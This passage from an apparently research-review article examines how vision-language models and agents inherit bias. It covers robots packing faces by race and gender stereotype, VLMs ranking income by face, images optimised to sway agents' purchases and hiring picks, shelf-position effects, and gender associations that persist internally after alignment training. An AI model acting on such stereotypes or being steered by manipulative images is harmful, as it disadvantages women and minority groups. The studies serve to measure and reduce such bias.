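| Vision | 97%, 0 | 58%, 8 | 40%, 3 | 56%, 18 |
| Both | 97%, 0 | 63%, 7 | 97%, 1 | 81%, 10 |

Kavuri and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder is more biased than the text part in CLIP, but that the reverse is true in PaliGemma 2. The CLIP result is fairly convincing because retraining the vision encoder narrowed the gap and slightly improved accuracy. It also agrees with Weng and colleagues' result for GLIP.

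Retraining PaliGemma 2's encoder also narrowed the gap, but it did so by making the model do badly with both men and women. Accuracy on photos of one person fell from 63% to 40%. The language model had not adapted to the altered encoder, so this run can't be used to measure how much of the original bias came from the encoder.

The study reports consistent results across its methods, but one method is an exception. It trains a model on stereotypical examples, then subtracts part of the resulting change from the original weights. On photos of two people, this left an accuracy gap of 8 points when applied to CLIP's text encoder and 33 points when applied to the vision encoder. The smaller gap is weak evidence that the text encoder is more biased, because accuracy with the altered text encoder was only 6%, and the gap between two such low accuracies is a poor measure of bias.

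Retraining shows where the bias can be corrected, which may not be where it arose. The language model in PaliGemma 2 has about five times as many parameters as the encoder, so it may have more capacity to learn to correct bias in the encoder's output. It could correct gender bias because the encoder's output still contained enough information to identify men and women almost perfectly.

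## How agents choose when they judge by images

In most tests of bias transfer, a VLM answers questions about something visible in a photo. But an agent that shops, books hotels or screens applicants often has to choose between pictures when no visible fact determines the right choice. Learned preferences can then affect the result more.

### A robot that packed faces into a box

The clearest case of a CLIP-based system acting on people's appearance is a simulated robot arm. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) tested CLIPort, a published system that moves objects on a table in response to commands such as "pack the yellow block in the brown box". CLIPort was trained on ten tabletop tasks and used a frozen copy of OpenAI's CLIP to help match the words of a command to the objects in view.

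The researchers covered blocks with 597 passport-style photos from the Chicago Face Database. In each trial, they placed two blocks in front of the robot, showing people of different race-gender groups. The robot received one of 62 commands, such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box", and could make up to three moves. Everyone in the photos wore a grey shirt, and nothing visible identified anyone as a doctor or a criminal.

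Across 1.3 million trials, the robot packed about 50% of the blocks with men's faces and 40% of those with women's faces. These are the rounded figures in the study's text; its chart appears to show 49% and 42%. The largest gap was 11.7 percentage points, between Asian men and Black women.

The robot chose Black men about 10% more often when told to pack the "criminal" block than when told to pack the "person" block, and Latino men about 10% more often for "janitor". It was less likely to choose women of any ethnicity for "doctor", and more likely to choose Black and Latina women for "homemaker".

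Hundt and colleagues count any statistically significant difference between groups as a malignant stereotype. With this many trials, a difference of less than one percentage point can qualify, so the sizes of the gaps are more informative than their finding that 27 of 28 pairs of groups differed. They also report that the robot left both blocks alone in only 33% of trials. CLIPort could not recognise an improper command, so even in these trials the robot probably failed to find a match rather than refused.

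CLIP is the most likely source of the links between faces and words like "criminal", because the rest of the system had learned only to move objects. However, the researchers did not repeat the experiment with a different encoder. CLIPort also used CLIP's text encoder, which VLMs normally discard, so the result does not apply directly to current agents.

### Faces in newer models

A VLM's language model can decline to judge people by their faces, but it often doesn't. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with 48 real photos of people in six occupations, including chief executives, nurses and cooks. The researchers used an image editor to make ten versions of each photo, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders, keeping the clothes, pose and background the same.

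The researchers then showed five VLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two versions of the same photo and asked who appeared to earn more, who appeared more educated, or whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching. They asked every question twice, swapping the order of the photos, and kept a comparison only if the model chose the same version both times. They discarded 19.2% of comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer.

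The models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as the safer people to approach. When judging income, they often favoured white men and ranked Black women below nearly every other group. The results for education varied more between models.

Only the face changed, so the background cannot explain these choices, as it could in tests on ordinary photos. But the income question is ambiguous because men earn more than women on average, and a model's answers might reflect that statistic rather than a judgment about what people deserve. An agent that used the same guesses to set pay would still disadvantage women.

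### Edited photos of products, homes and candidates

Presentation can sway a choice even when the object or person stays the same. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine VLMs, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which newer versions have since replaced. The models bought products, screened job candidates, searched for houses and chose hotels, with 100 starting images for each task. The candidates were computer-generated people, and the houses had similar prices.

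The researchers first gave an image editor a simple instruction, such as to make a hotel more appealing without changing the space. They then improved the edits over 10 to 30 rounds, using a VLM's feedback to decide what to try next. Finally, the nine VLMs chose between two versions at a time, again with each pair shown in both orders.

The simple edits raised an image's chance of selection by roughly 0.2 to 0.4, and the optimised edits often added another 0.1 to 0.3. The table shows how often each version was chosen over the other two, using images from the researchers' own optimisation method. The middle column is an average over the nine models, and the last column is from a test with 64 people.

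| Version | VLMs | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28% | 29% |
| Simple edit | 55% | 59% |
| Optimised | 70% | 66% |

To find out what the successful edits had in common, the researchers had one model describe the changes and another group the descriptions into themes:

| Task | Recurring changes |
|---|---|
| Products | Furnished rooms or gardens instead of plain backgrounds, props, golden light, hands using the product |
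| Job candidates | Suits and ties, office backgrounds, head-and-shoulders framing, smiles |
| Houses | Dusk light, lusher gardens, patios and pools, no power lines or parked cars |
| Hotels | Plants, velvet and marble furniture, warm light, well-dressed guests |

When the editor applied these themes directly to 20 new images per task, the results beat the simple edits in three of the four tasks, so the themes were more than after-the-fact descriptions. The exception was products, where the general themes suited some categories badly.

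The edits were meant to change only presentation, but several also changed what was being offered. A pool is worth money to a house buyer, and a guest may well prefer better furniture. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that such additions can make a choice partly rational. When they asked people to match each original with its optimised version, both raters got 11 of the 400 pairs wrong, and ten of those showed job candidates. Most images therefore stayed recognisable, but that doesn't rule out edits that improved the property itself.

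People and VLMs responded almost equally to the edits. This makes it hard to argue that the models' taste is very different from people's, or that it must come from web captions. But their choices diverged in a second test, in which 50 people compared the finished images from three optimisation methods. Two of the methods used a VLM to compare images at every step, while the third used a model to criticise the written editing instructions instead. Images from the third method won only 13–31% of their comparisons when VLMs judged, but 51% when people did.

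The test was too small to detect slight preferences among people, but it should have revealed one as strong as the VLMs'. The optimisation apparently found features that affect VLMs' choices but have little effect on people's. Only Gemini 3 Flash judged the images during optimisation, yet models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba favoured the same ones. The developers may have used similar web data or training methods, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

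The researchers also tried to protect the models by using an image editor to make irrelevant features of the two pictures more alike before each choice. Three passes brought the choices closer to an even split than one pass did, but the optimised image kept an advantage. The models also changed their answers more often when the order of the pictures was reversed. People's preference for the optimised image fell too, from about 74% to 55% on average across the tasks. Part of the effect came from making the plain image fancier, which is questionable if a buyer wants to know what a house looks like.

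### Products and positions on a shelf

When an agent chooses from a shelf, an observer can easily mistake another influence for a preference for certain products. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) made images of shelves with 12 products each, in 24 retail categories. They rotated the products so that each one occupied every position, and varied which letter from A to L labelled it. The pack photos came from a store simulator that Lee (2026) offers retailers in *TwinStore* for testing packs and layouts on simulated shoppers.

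The model named the letter of the product it would buy. The researchers assumed that the probability of choosing product $j$ depends on three separate effects:

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{\alpha_j+\gamma_j+\delta_j}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha_k+\gamma_k+\delta_k}}$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the effect of the product's letter, $\gamma_j$ the effect of its position and $\delta_j$ the effect of the product itself. The sum runs over all 12 products. Because the products' positions and letters changed independently, the researchers could estimate each effect separately.

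Three models available as online services, Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, followed instructions well. When only one product met a shopper's need, the models picked it on 90–96% of the shelves, compared with 8% for guessing. They bought less of a product at a higher price when told to shop on a budget, but otherwise showed no clear response to price. Precise instructions therefore leave less room for an agent's implicit preferences.

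When several products met the request, the pack images affected which one the models chose. The models' preferences correlated at only 0.56 to 0.60 with their preferences when they read the same products as a text list. Changing the camera angle or the wording of the request had much less effect, and the preferences persisted when the images were mirrored or rotated. Kim and colleagues conclude that packs influence preferences in ways that product names do not. This is convincing, but packs also show printed claims and brand names, so visual style may not explain the difference.

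Moving a product from the bottom shelf to the top also multiplied the odds that a model would choose it by 1.9 to 3.3 (0.66 to 1.18 log-odds). When people chose from photos of shelves, the same move multiplied the odds by only about 1.1 (0.11 log-odds). The letter A had an even larger effect in some models, multiplying the odds by 2.3 to 8.8 compared with an average letter.

Two further tests rule out the possibility that Claude and Qwen prefer the top shelf because web photos show shops displaying their best products at eye level. When the researchers turned the image upside down, both models favoured the bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the picture. When the four shelves were shown as separate images in random order, the models favoured whichever shelf came first.

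An encoder that processes each image separately gives a shelf the same vectors whether it comes first or last. The preference must then arise later, when the language model processes the visual tokens in sequence. This assumes that these models handle images in the usual way, since their developers have not published the designs. A preference for the letter A is also a familiar problem in text-only multiple-choice tests of language models. Neither effect is evidence about the values in captions.

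The result for GPT-6 Luna is less certain, since its top-shelf advantage could be anywhere from 0.02 to 1.55. Two small open models preferred the bottom shelf. With any of these models, a company that tests a new pack in only one position may measure the effect of the position instead of the pack. Subtracting letter and position effects estimated on other categories improved the ranking of products. For Claude, this raised the correlation with product preferences measured in other versions of the shelves from 0.44 to 0.54.

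Cherep and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and set aside inconsistent answers, so position cannot explain the preference for suits and warm light in their experiment.

### Where a preference could come from

A taste for commercial-looking images could come from at least four sources, and more than one may be involved.

Shops and stock-photo agencies supply many of the captions that encoders learn from, so an encoder might place polished photos close to the words sellers use. This is plausible because the LAION aesthetics predictor predicts aesthetic ratings from CLIP's vectors.

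**The language model.** Web text includes advice about staging a house for sale and dressing for an interview. A language model could learn from it that buyers like warm light, and the encoder would only detect that the light is warm.

**Later training.** Instruction examples and human ratings may reward answers that favour professional-looking pictures. Developers rarely publish this data.

**Human preferences.** People influence all the other sources, since they write the captions and the advice and rate the answers. A model may also predict their preferences correctly. One instruction to the VLM judge in the hotel optimisation was to choose the version that would make more people want to book, which a model with no preferences of its own could do well.

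Tests without images show how much a language model alone can contribute to an agent's choices. For *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026), Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues wrote descriptions of 3,157 traffic scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They added one detail about the pedestrian and asked four language models whether the car should stop. Qwen-3 stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the description gave no gender, 61% of those described as female and 10% of those described as paralysed. The other three models stopped almost every time, though some of them also stopped less often for disabled pedestrians.

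An earlier experiment, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), also used only text. The language model Mistral 7B was more likely to assign a robot a harmful action when the prompt described a person as Black, Palestinian or Jewish than as Japanese or European. Since a language model can produce this behaviour from text alone, finding it in a robot with a camera and a caption-trained encoder does not show that the encoder caused it.

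Yoldas and colleagues also tested four VLMs on street photos. For each model, they selected photos it had labeled as showing a pedestrian who meant to cross and a need to stop, then asked it whether the car should stop. The typical stopping rate ranged from 1% for LLaVA-NeXT to 30% for Qwen-3-VL, and in most of the models it varied widely with the pedestrian's gender, skin tone, ethnicity or religion. However, the models assigned these demographic labels themselves, and the photos differed in many other ways. The test can therefore show that a model's decisions correlate with its labels, but not that a person's appearance changed the decision.

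The same problem arises when robots handle objects and no people are involved. In *RoboView-Bias*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had three simulated robot agents pick up objects in 141 colours. All three succeeded more often with strong colours such as red than with grey or white. The researchers call this bias "likely inherited" from the underlying vision models. That is plausible, because captions often name bright colours.

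But the bias in their experiment could also have other causes. One agent, π0, learned the task from demonstrations that varied the object's shape and position but not its colour, and the default colour was apparently red. In another agent, MOKA, a VLM described the same block inconsistently to a separate program that had to locate it. Rewriting the instructions to match the scene reduced MOKA's bias by 54.5% without changing an encoder. At least in MOKA, much of the bias seems to have come from poor communication between its parts.

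### An experiment that changes only the encoder

To find out what captions contribute, researchers would have to change the captions and keep everything else the same. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Train one group of encoders on web images with their original alt-text. Train a second group on the same images with plain descriptions that name the contents and leave out sales language. Each group needs several encoders with different random starting values, because two encoders trained the same way can still differ.
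2. Attach each encoder to the same frozen language model, and train every connector on the same data. That data should contain no advertising and no ratings of images.
3. Show each VLM the original and edited photos from the *Visual Persuasion* tasks, in both orders, and record how often it chooses the edited version.
4. Give the language model written descriptions of the same photos, without the images, and ask it to choose again.
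5. Put all the VLMs through the same alignment training and repeat the test.

As an invented example, suppose VLMs with alt-text encoders choose the edited photo 75% of the time and the others choose it 65% of the time. The log-odds are 1.10 and 0.62, so the difference due to the captions is 0.48. If the language model chooses the edited version 60% of the time from descriptions alone, its log-odds are 0.41. That would suggest that much of the preference that remains without alt-text encoders is already in the language model. Any change after step 5 would come from alignment training.

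Ramos and colleagues' comparison of ten encoders could not detect a preference that all ten had learned from LAION. This design could, because its two groups of encoders would learn from different captions. A third group, trained on the same images without text, would show whether the images alone can produce the preference.

The researchers would also have to check which features each encoder represents. If the plain descriptions rarely mentioned light, the second group might represent warm light too faintly for the language model to respond to it. The captions would still have caused the difference between the groups, but by changing how strongly the encoder represents warm light, not by teaching it to associate warm light with something desirable. To distinguish these cases, the researchers could train a simple classifier on each encoder's output and test how well it detects warm light,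 suits and furnished rooms.

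## What training the language model cannot restore

Developers often freeze the encoder and correct an agent's mistakes by training its language model. This can work only if the visual tokens contain the information the agent needs.

### The data processing inequality

Let $F$ be a feature of a scene, such as whether a kettle's cord is frayed. $X$ is the photo, $Z$ the visual tokens and $A$ the agent's answer. The language model receives $Z$ but not $X$, so its answer can depend on the cord only through the tokens. A basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

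$$I(F;A)\le I(F;Z)\le I(F;X)$$

Here $I(F;A)$ is the mutual information between the feature and the answer: how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if they are unrelated. The proof splits the information that $Z$ and $A$ jointly carry about $F$ in two ways:

$$I(F;Z)+I(F;A\mid Z)=I(F;A)+I(F;Z\mid A)$$

Once the tokens are known, the answer adds no information about the cord, so the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so $I(F;Z)$ is at least as large as $I(F;A)$. This holds for every language model, whatever its size or training.

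Suppose 200 of 1,000 kettles have frayed cords and fraying leaves no trace in the tokens. An agent that always answers "intact" is right 80% of the time and wrong about every frayed cord. Training might make it answer "frayed" more often, but it would do so equally often for both kinds of kettle. If it answers "frayed" with probability $r$, its accuracy is

$$0.2r+0.8(1-r)=0.8-0.6r$$

At $r=0.5$ the agent finds 100 frayed cords, wrongly flags 400 intact ones and is right half the time. Training can still teach it to choose the safer default, but cannot teach it to tell the two kinds of kettle apart. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed frayed cord as ten, always answering "frayed" causes 800 units, compared with 2,000 for always answering "intact".

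### Context, abstention and another view

An agent can sometimes infer a missing detail from a correlated one. Suppose a quarter of the kettles look old, and 60% of those have frayed cords. Flagging every old kettle would find 75% of the frayed cords and raise accuracy to 85%. But the tokens carry information about the cord only through the kettle's age, so the agent would still miss every frayed cord on a newer kettle. When the missing detail concerns a person, the same strategy amounts to judging them by their apparent group.

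Training can also teach a model to abstain when it cannot determine the answer. But if the tokens contain no trace of fraying, the model cannot distinguish frayed cords from intact ones, and would have to abstain on every question about cords. *CLIP-UP* (2025) presents a method that detects unanswerable visual questions by using a variant of CLIP to measure how well the image and text match. In one test, LLaVA-1.5 with this method handled 74.8% of unanswerable questions correctly, but only 44.8% of ordinary ones. The method would not help with the cords if CLIP gave frayed and intact ones the same similarity score.

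An agent that can ask for a close-up has a better option, because a new photo produces new tokens. This helps if the cord was too small or partly hidden in the first photo, but not if the encoder doesn't represent fraying at any size.

### Why complete loss is rare

An encoder can retain visual details such as fraying even if the captions never mention them and training doesn't reward representing them. CLIP's contrastive loss acts directly on a summary vector of the image, while VLMs usually take the patch vectors as input. In the CLIP encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, the final summary vector has 768 numbers. The 576 patch vectors have 1,024 numbers each, for a total of about 590,000. That is more than the photo's 338,688 pixel values, so the patch vectors have room for many details that the summary leaves out.

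Many VLMs also take the patch vectors from the second-to-last layer. *GalLoP* (2024), a method for adapting CLIP, explains that patch vectors from the last layer are poor because only the summary vector receives a training signal there. *Multimodal Language Models See Better When They Look Shallower* (2025) found that the last layer was not the best choice on any of its four benchmarks and suggests that the contrastive loss suppresses local details in that layer.

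*Instruction-Guided Fusion of Multi-Layer Visual Features in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes five versions of LLaVA, each trained on a different layer of a 24-layer encoder. Layer 23 gave the best overall results, but layer 12 was best for fine-grained tasks. Layer 6 did badly on everything, even though its complete output contains at least as much information about the photo as any later layer. The later layers must have made the information easier for the language model to use.

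These results concern CLIP, and SigLIP's last layer may behave differently. SigLIP pools the final patch vectors to form its summary of the image, so its loss acts on them more directly than CLIP's does.

*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) measured how much a language model can recover from patch vectors. It compared OpenAI's CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same frozen image encoder, on pairs of photos that differed in whether an object was to the left or right of another. A model passed a pair only if it chose the right caption for both photos, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing. CLIP passed 1.9% of the pairs and LLaVA-1.5 passed 93.2%. CLIP did worse than guessing because it usually chose the same caption for both photos.

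When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA on the summary vector alone, it got only 8.7% of the pairs right, compared with 68.9% for a similarly trained version with patch vectors. Training CLIP further on LLaVA's data with its image encoder frozen did not improve CLIP's score. The encoder had therefore preserved the difference between left and right, but not in a form CLIP's own matching could use. The order of the visual tokens probably helps, since a mug on the left appears in different tokens from a mug on the right.

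A language model can also do some of the encoder's work. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) disabled parts of the self-attention in three CLIP-based VLMs. When the visual vectors contained less information about the surrounding parts of the image, the language model could largely compensate for the loss.

### Absent, hard to decode or unused

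A model may fail to report a visible feature for different reasons, which call for different remedies:

| State of the information | Meaning | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No method can infer the feature from the tokens better than guessing | Another view or a changed encoder |
| Hard to decode | A sufficiently complex method could infer it, but a simple one cannot | More training of the connector and language model |
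| Unused | A simple method can read it, but the model's answer does not reflect it | Training or prompting that directs the model to it |

Researchers usually look for the information with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds on new images, the information is present. If it fails, the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple.

In *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), Chandhok, Fan and colleagues give an example of each outcome. They trained probes on the output of the encoder and the connector, then compared them with the VLM's answers. They also trained some probes on shuffled labels to check that the probes were not just memorising examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the smaller LLaVA-1.5.

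| Task | Guessing | Encoder probe | Connector probe | VLM's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breed | 7 | 92 | 89 | 20 |
| Number of objects, 1 to 4 | 25 | 93 | 94 | 81 |
| Relative position | 25 | 50 | 51 | 63 |

The model had enough information to identify the breeds but made little use of it. Chandhok and colleagues point out that only 0.17% of LLaVA's instruction examples were about dog breeds.

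The paper attributes the loss of position information to the encoder, but the VLM answered more accurately than the probe, and a larger LLaVA-1.5 reached 74% with a similar encoder probe score. A language model without the image scored only 26%, so the VLMs were not guessing from typical arrangements. By the data processing inequality, the tokens must have contained more information about position than the probe found. The probe averaged all the patch vectors before classifying them, which discards their order.

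### Pairs of images that CLIP confuses

An older paper, *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024), makes the best-known case that vision encoders miss visible details. It searched ImageNet and LAION for pairs of images that CLIP encoded similarly but DINOv2, which was trained without captions, did not. Each pair had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. The researchers looked for the visible difference in each of 150 such pairs and wrote a simple question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

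People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A VLM earned credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, and every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The questions fall into nine types, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. Larger CLIP-type encoders trained on more data improved clearly on only two, colour and the state of an object.

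CLIP and the VLMs built on it also tended to fail on the same types of question. For LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, the correlation with CLIP's scores was above 0.7. Tong and colleagues conclude that the encoder's weaknesses pass to the VLM. This is plausible, but the correlations rest on only nine question types, and some of those may be harder for any model.

Two images with a CLIP similarity of 0.95 still have different vectors. If both vectors have length 1, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2(1-0.95)}$, or about 0.32. A language model could learn to use a difference of that size, and later results suggest that some do. Li and colleagues tested three VLMs with the same frozen CLIP encoder on these pairs, using the probability of a "yes" to each caption instead of written answers. The VLMs scored from 31% to 50%, while CLIP scored 14%.

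Tong and colleagues' results also show how much the rest of the model matters. At the same image resolution, the original LLaVA scored 6.0%, while LLaVA-1.5, which has a newer language model and more training data, scored 24.7%. Adding visual tokens from DINOv2 raised LLaVA-1.5's score only to 28.0%. The second encoder helped, but most of the improvement over the original LLaVA came with CLIP as the only vision encoder.

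### VLMs that do worse than their encoders

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs directly with their encoders. It tested four encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, each connected to the same language model, Vicuna. The encoders and the language model stayed frozen while the connectors were trained.

The six tasks required little knowledge beyond the image. To match points, for example, the researchers compared a marked patch in one photo with four marked patches in another and chose the most similar. Only the depth task needed extra training to read the encoder's output. The researchers then gave the VLMs the same problems as multiple-choice questions, with the real images and with blank ones. The table gives the percentage correct for SigLIP.

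| Task | Guessing | Encoder alone | VLM | VLM with blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the same point in another photo of a scene | 25 | 63 | 25 | 24 |
| Match parts of similar objects | 25 | 39 | 30 | 32 |
| Match parts with the same function | 25 | 25 | 15 | 16 |
| Choose the nearer object | 50 | 84 | 66 | 61 |
| Match an art style | 50 | 74 | 43 | 43 |
| Find the odd object out | 25–33 | 59 | 32 | 31 |

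On most tasks, the VLM did about as well without the image as with it. Function matching is an exception to the general argument because SigLIP itself did no better than guessing, so its result does not show that the information was available.

Fu and colleagues found that most of the information remained through the connector and the language model's layers. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt helped only slightly. They then trained the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, with the same number of trainable parameters each time. Training the language model brought the largest gains on most tasks and reduced the model's bias toward particular answer letters.

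The comparison is somewhat unfair to the VLMs, because the researchers specified which patches to compare in the encoder test, while a VLM had to find the marked points and match them to the letters A to D. Freezing the language model also kept it from adapting to images. But Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the parts together, usually lost accuracy in the same way.

### Errors with the evidence encoded

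In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a VLM answers wrongly even though its visual tokens contain the evidence for the right answer. They tested LLaVA-1.6, which has a CLIP encoder, and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters. The models had to identify the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photos, choosing from a list of 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes.

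Their probe, VELens, uses the language model's own vocabulary:

1. At each layer, it takes the visual tokens inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, and applies the step that the language model normally uses to choose its next word. This ranks all the words in the vocabulary for each token.
2. For a yellow car, it calculates the share of the other colour words that rank below "yellow". A score of 1 means that "yellow" beats them all.
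3. It averages these scores over the box. A simple classifier then uses the averages from all the layers to decide whether the tokens contain evidence of yellow.

A separate probe checks for evidence of the object, and both probes must succeed. In the version that worked best, this second probe measured the attention from the object's name in the question to the box. The visual tokens come before the question in both VLMs, so the colour evidence cannot come from the question's wording.

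Given one attribute that people had labelled as present and one they had labelled as absent, the combined probe scored the present one higher about 95% of the time for LLaVA and 91% for Qwen. It also found evidence for the correct answer in 84.4% of the questions LLaVA answered wrongly and 70.0% of those Qwen answered wrongly.

Because the probe makes mistakes, the researchers also calculated a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors with the evidence encoded, and $d$ the share in which the probe finds it. They added noise to each object, weak enough for a person still to see the right answer, and measured the share $n$ of the original errors in which the probe now found nothing. They assume that the probe would find nothing at least this often when the evidence is truly absent. Errors without evidence make up $1-\mu$ of the total, so

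$$1-d\ge n(1-\mu)\quad\text{and therefore}\quad \mu\ge 1-\frac{1-d}{n}$$

The resulting lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. A similar calculation with the surroundings blurred gives an upper bound, but the blur changed the probe's results too little for that bound to be informative.

The lower bound depends heavily on the assumption about noise. LLaVA's figure implies that $n$ was about 0.69. If the encoder recognised a fire hydrant but lost its colour, the language model might still rank "red" highly because hydrants are often red, and the probe would wrongly count this as visual evidence. Such mistakes could be rarer with noise, which also hides the hydrant. If the probe found nothing in only 40% of the cases without evidence, the lower bound would fall to 61%.

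This problem may be less common when the model answers wrongly, because a guess based on the typical colour would often support the wrong answer instead of the right one. But the probe also tests each colour separately, so it could detect evidence for both red and orange without there being enough to choose the correct one.

A further experiment supports the researchers' interpretation. They increased the attention that the text paid to the visual tokens inside the object's box. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the other errors, but made 4.7% of the correct answers wrong. Since three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, directing attention to the right place is only a partial solution. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) also improved the accuracy of LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without retraining, by highlighting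 the regions that a model's deeper layers attended to.

### Features that captions seldom mention

Veikherman and colleagues' estimates may not apply to the details that captions most often omit. Colours, materials and shapes have common one-word names, and sellers have good reason to use them. A frayed cord or a look of unease is harder to name, and VELens can only look for concepts expressible in the model's vocabulary. Even among the attributes tested, the probe detected shape less reliably than colour or material. The Qwen2.5-VL results also provide little evidence about frozen encoders, because that model's encoder kept changing during joint training.

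Other evidence shows that a feature can survive even if captions rarely mention it. Very few web captions describe spatial relations, yet LLaVA-1.5 could distinguish left from right almost perfectly in Li and colleagues' photos. Captions rarely give counts either, but *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that simple probes could predict the true number of objects from a VLM's internal vectors when the VLM answered incorrectly. Strengthening the direction the probes identified also improved one model's counting. The counting tests used synthetic images with one to nine objects and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

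Counts and positions may be unusually easy to preserve, because an encoder that recognises each object also produces tokens in a particular order. This does not help preserve whether a cord is frayed, which depends on fine texture in a few patches. An encoder can recognise the cord without representing its condition.

To find out whether the information is absent, researchers could photograph the same kettles with intact and frayed cords and train probes of increasing complexity on the patch vectors. They would also need to test people on the photos at the encoder's resolution, in case the damage is too small to see. If people and a probe on DINOv2 can detect the fraying but no probe on CLIP can, CLIP has probably lost the detail or made it very hard to decode. If a simple probe on CLIP can detect it but the VLM still labels frayed cords as intact, it is better to start by training the language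 model.

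## What alignment training hides and what it changes

Training the language model cannot restore details missing from the visual tokens, but it can teach a VLM not to state an unwanted association that the tokens contain. The association may still affect what an agent does. For example, an agent that never writes that nurses are women could still rank men lower for nursing jobs, and a developer who checks only the wording of its answers would miss this.

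### Pictures that hide a person's gender

In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (May 2026) looked for associations that VLMs have but do not express. They used an image generator to make over 800 pictures of people at work, such as faceless figures or workers in full protective gear. The pictures cover 15 occupations, and a human annotator discarded any with visible signs of gender.

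The researchers showed the pictures to four open VLMs with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first asked each model to describe what the person was doing. Then they asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" and allowed only a one-word answer.

Both Qwen models and InternVL2.5 described almost everyone in gender-neutral terms. LLaVA-1.6 did so less consistently, and called 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners men. When forced to guess gender, all four models mostly chose "male", even for several jobs that women usually do. The table gives the percentage of "male" guesses for seven of the occupations.

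| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7% | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Florist | 66% | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Nurse | 87% | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

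The guesses don't follow employment statistics or stereotypes very closely. Qwen2-VL guessed "female" for 37% of the pilots but only 12% of the hairdressers. The lean toward "male" may come partly from the pictures, because a figure without long hair, makeup or other signs of femininity can look male to people too. Requiring people to guess as well would show how much of the lean comes from the pictures.

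The wording of the request also affects which gender LLaVA assigns. Its open descriptions labeled 27% of the hairdressers as women and 8% as men, but when prompted to guess their gender, it output "male" for 97% of them.

### Gender associations inside the language model

To look for associations behind the answers, Marin-Llobet and colleagues developed the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS). It compares a visual token at some layer of the language model with a list of 21 female words, such as "mother", and 21 male words, such as "husband". The score for token $t$ at layer $\ell$ is

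$$\text{LALS}(t,\ell)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{N}_k}g_i$$

where $\mathcal{N}_k$ is the set of the $k=20$ words closest to the token, and $g_i$ is 1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. If 15 of the 20 closest words are female, the score is 0.5. The score for a whole picture is the average over the 5% of tokens with the strongest scores in either direction.

The score seems to detect gender when it is visible. A kitchen without people scored close to zero, and adding a man or a woman moved the score in the expected direction at the spot where the person stood. Shuffling the gender labels of the words removed 98% of the signal.

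The pictures of ambiguous workers produced three patterns:

- For firefighters, construction workers and cleaners, the score leaned male from the first layers to the last, and usually grew stronger. The models guessed "male".
- For nurses and makeup artists, it leaned female, peaked about three quarters of the way through the model and then fell somewhat. Most guesses were "female".
- For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it leaned female in the middle layers but fell sharply near the end, in some cases to the male side. Most guesses were "male".

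No occupation leaned male in the middle layers and received mostly "female" guesses.

These associations influence the guesses. Removing the female-male direction from Qwen2-VL's visual tokens at layer 16, where the female signal peaked, lowered the share of "female" guesses from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers. Adding a female direction in the middle layers raised the share from about 22% to 100% across three occupations, while adding a random vector of the same length had almost no effect.

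To find out whether alignment training had caused the late fall in the female signal, the researchers compared Qwen2-VL with its base version, which had not been instruction-tuned. The same occupations leaned female or male in both versions. The late fall also appeared in both but was milder in the base version, so the asymmetry existed before tuning and grew during tuning.

This comparison covers one pair of models, with 25 pictures per occupation. It uses only the internal scores, so it does not show whether tuning made the guesses more male.

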